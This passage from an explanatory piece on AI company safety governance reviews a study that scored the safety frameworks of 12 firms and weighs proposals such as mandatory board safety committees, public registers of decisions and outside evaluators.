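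The 20% score covers six governance topics: board oversight, decision-making, internal advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency. On whether a company has an executive dedicated to risk, Anthropic scored 75%, Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25%, and the median was zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that it was unclear in most of the frameworks who had the final decision or a right of veto.

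These scores measure what companies have written down, as the study acknowledges, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. The method probably underrates OpenAI in particular, because the SSC's power to halt a release comes from a memorandum and a private contract rather than its framework. The study dates from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and OpenAI published its second framework. The criteria follow a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study, so a company could reasonably disagree about what deserves points.

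Even so, the low governance scores are hard to dismiss as a matter of how raters prefer to weight the criteria. A framework that doesn't make clear who has the final say is a poor basis for holding anyone responsible after an accident.

### Proposals to change the rules

Fan and Nguyen propose a legally required board safety committee as an alternative to the unusual structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they consider full of conflicts of interest. A clear advantage over a voluntary committee is that a chief executive or new owner could not simply abolish it.

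The main objection is that whoever elects the directors, such as Musk at SpaceX, would still control the committee. To make much difference at such a company, the law would have to protect committee members from removal or let someone other than the controlling shareholder choose them.

The proposal's limited reach is another difficulty. Alphabet and Meta are not startups, and company law in the United States varies by state. A new rule in Delaware would not bind SpaceX, which is a Texas corporation, and other companies could reincorporate elsewhere to avoid it.

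Rosenbacke and colleagues propose starting with disclosure, which a company could adopt without waiting for a new law or for its competitors. The company would publish who holds each power over its models and keep a register of important decisions. Each entry would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision beforehand, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. An independent supervisor would see the whole record, and the public would get a summary that named the person responsible. The names of those who objected would stay private so that junior staff could speak up safely.

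The register would cover the release decision and earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Those earlier choices may have made release almost inevitable by the time a model is ready. Companies would also publish how long they spent building a model and how long they spent checking it.

A register like this would have answered several questions outsiders still have about the SSC, including when it asked for delays and whether management changed its plans. Not For Private Gain has asked for similar records of OpenAI's directors' reasons. But a published record cannot stop a release, as the proposal acknowledges. It might also discourage honesty. If written warnings could later appear in a lawsuit, managers would have a reason to keep warnings out of writing, and staff might raise their worst fears only in conversation.

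Naming one person as responsible suits a release that Altman or Amodei approves, but the SSC and Anthropic's board decide by vote, and holding one member responsible for a collective decision could be unfair. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that naming someone is meant to prevent a committee from obscuring who is responsible, and that any later review should judge whether people handled the evidence and warnings properly, even if the outcome was bad.

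One longer-term plan is to give an outside supervisor the power to stop a model, at first by contract and later by law. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken a smaller step. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic, and Altman committed OpenAI to the same. Those evaluators will be able to see problems and warn about them but will have no veto.

A supervisor appointed by contract depends on terms that the company has to agree to and may later want to change. Ben & Jerry's independent directors also relied on a contract, and a court ruled that they could not sue on the company's behalf. A law would be harder to escape, but it would also let a government decide which models a company may release, and the government might use that power for reasons unrelated to safety.
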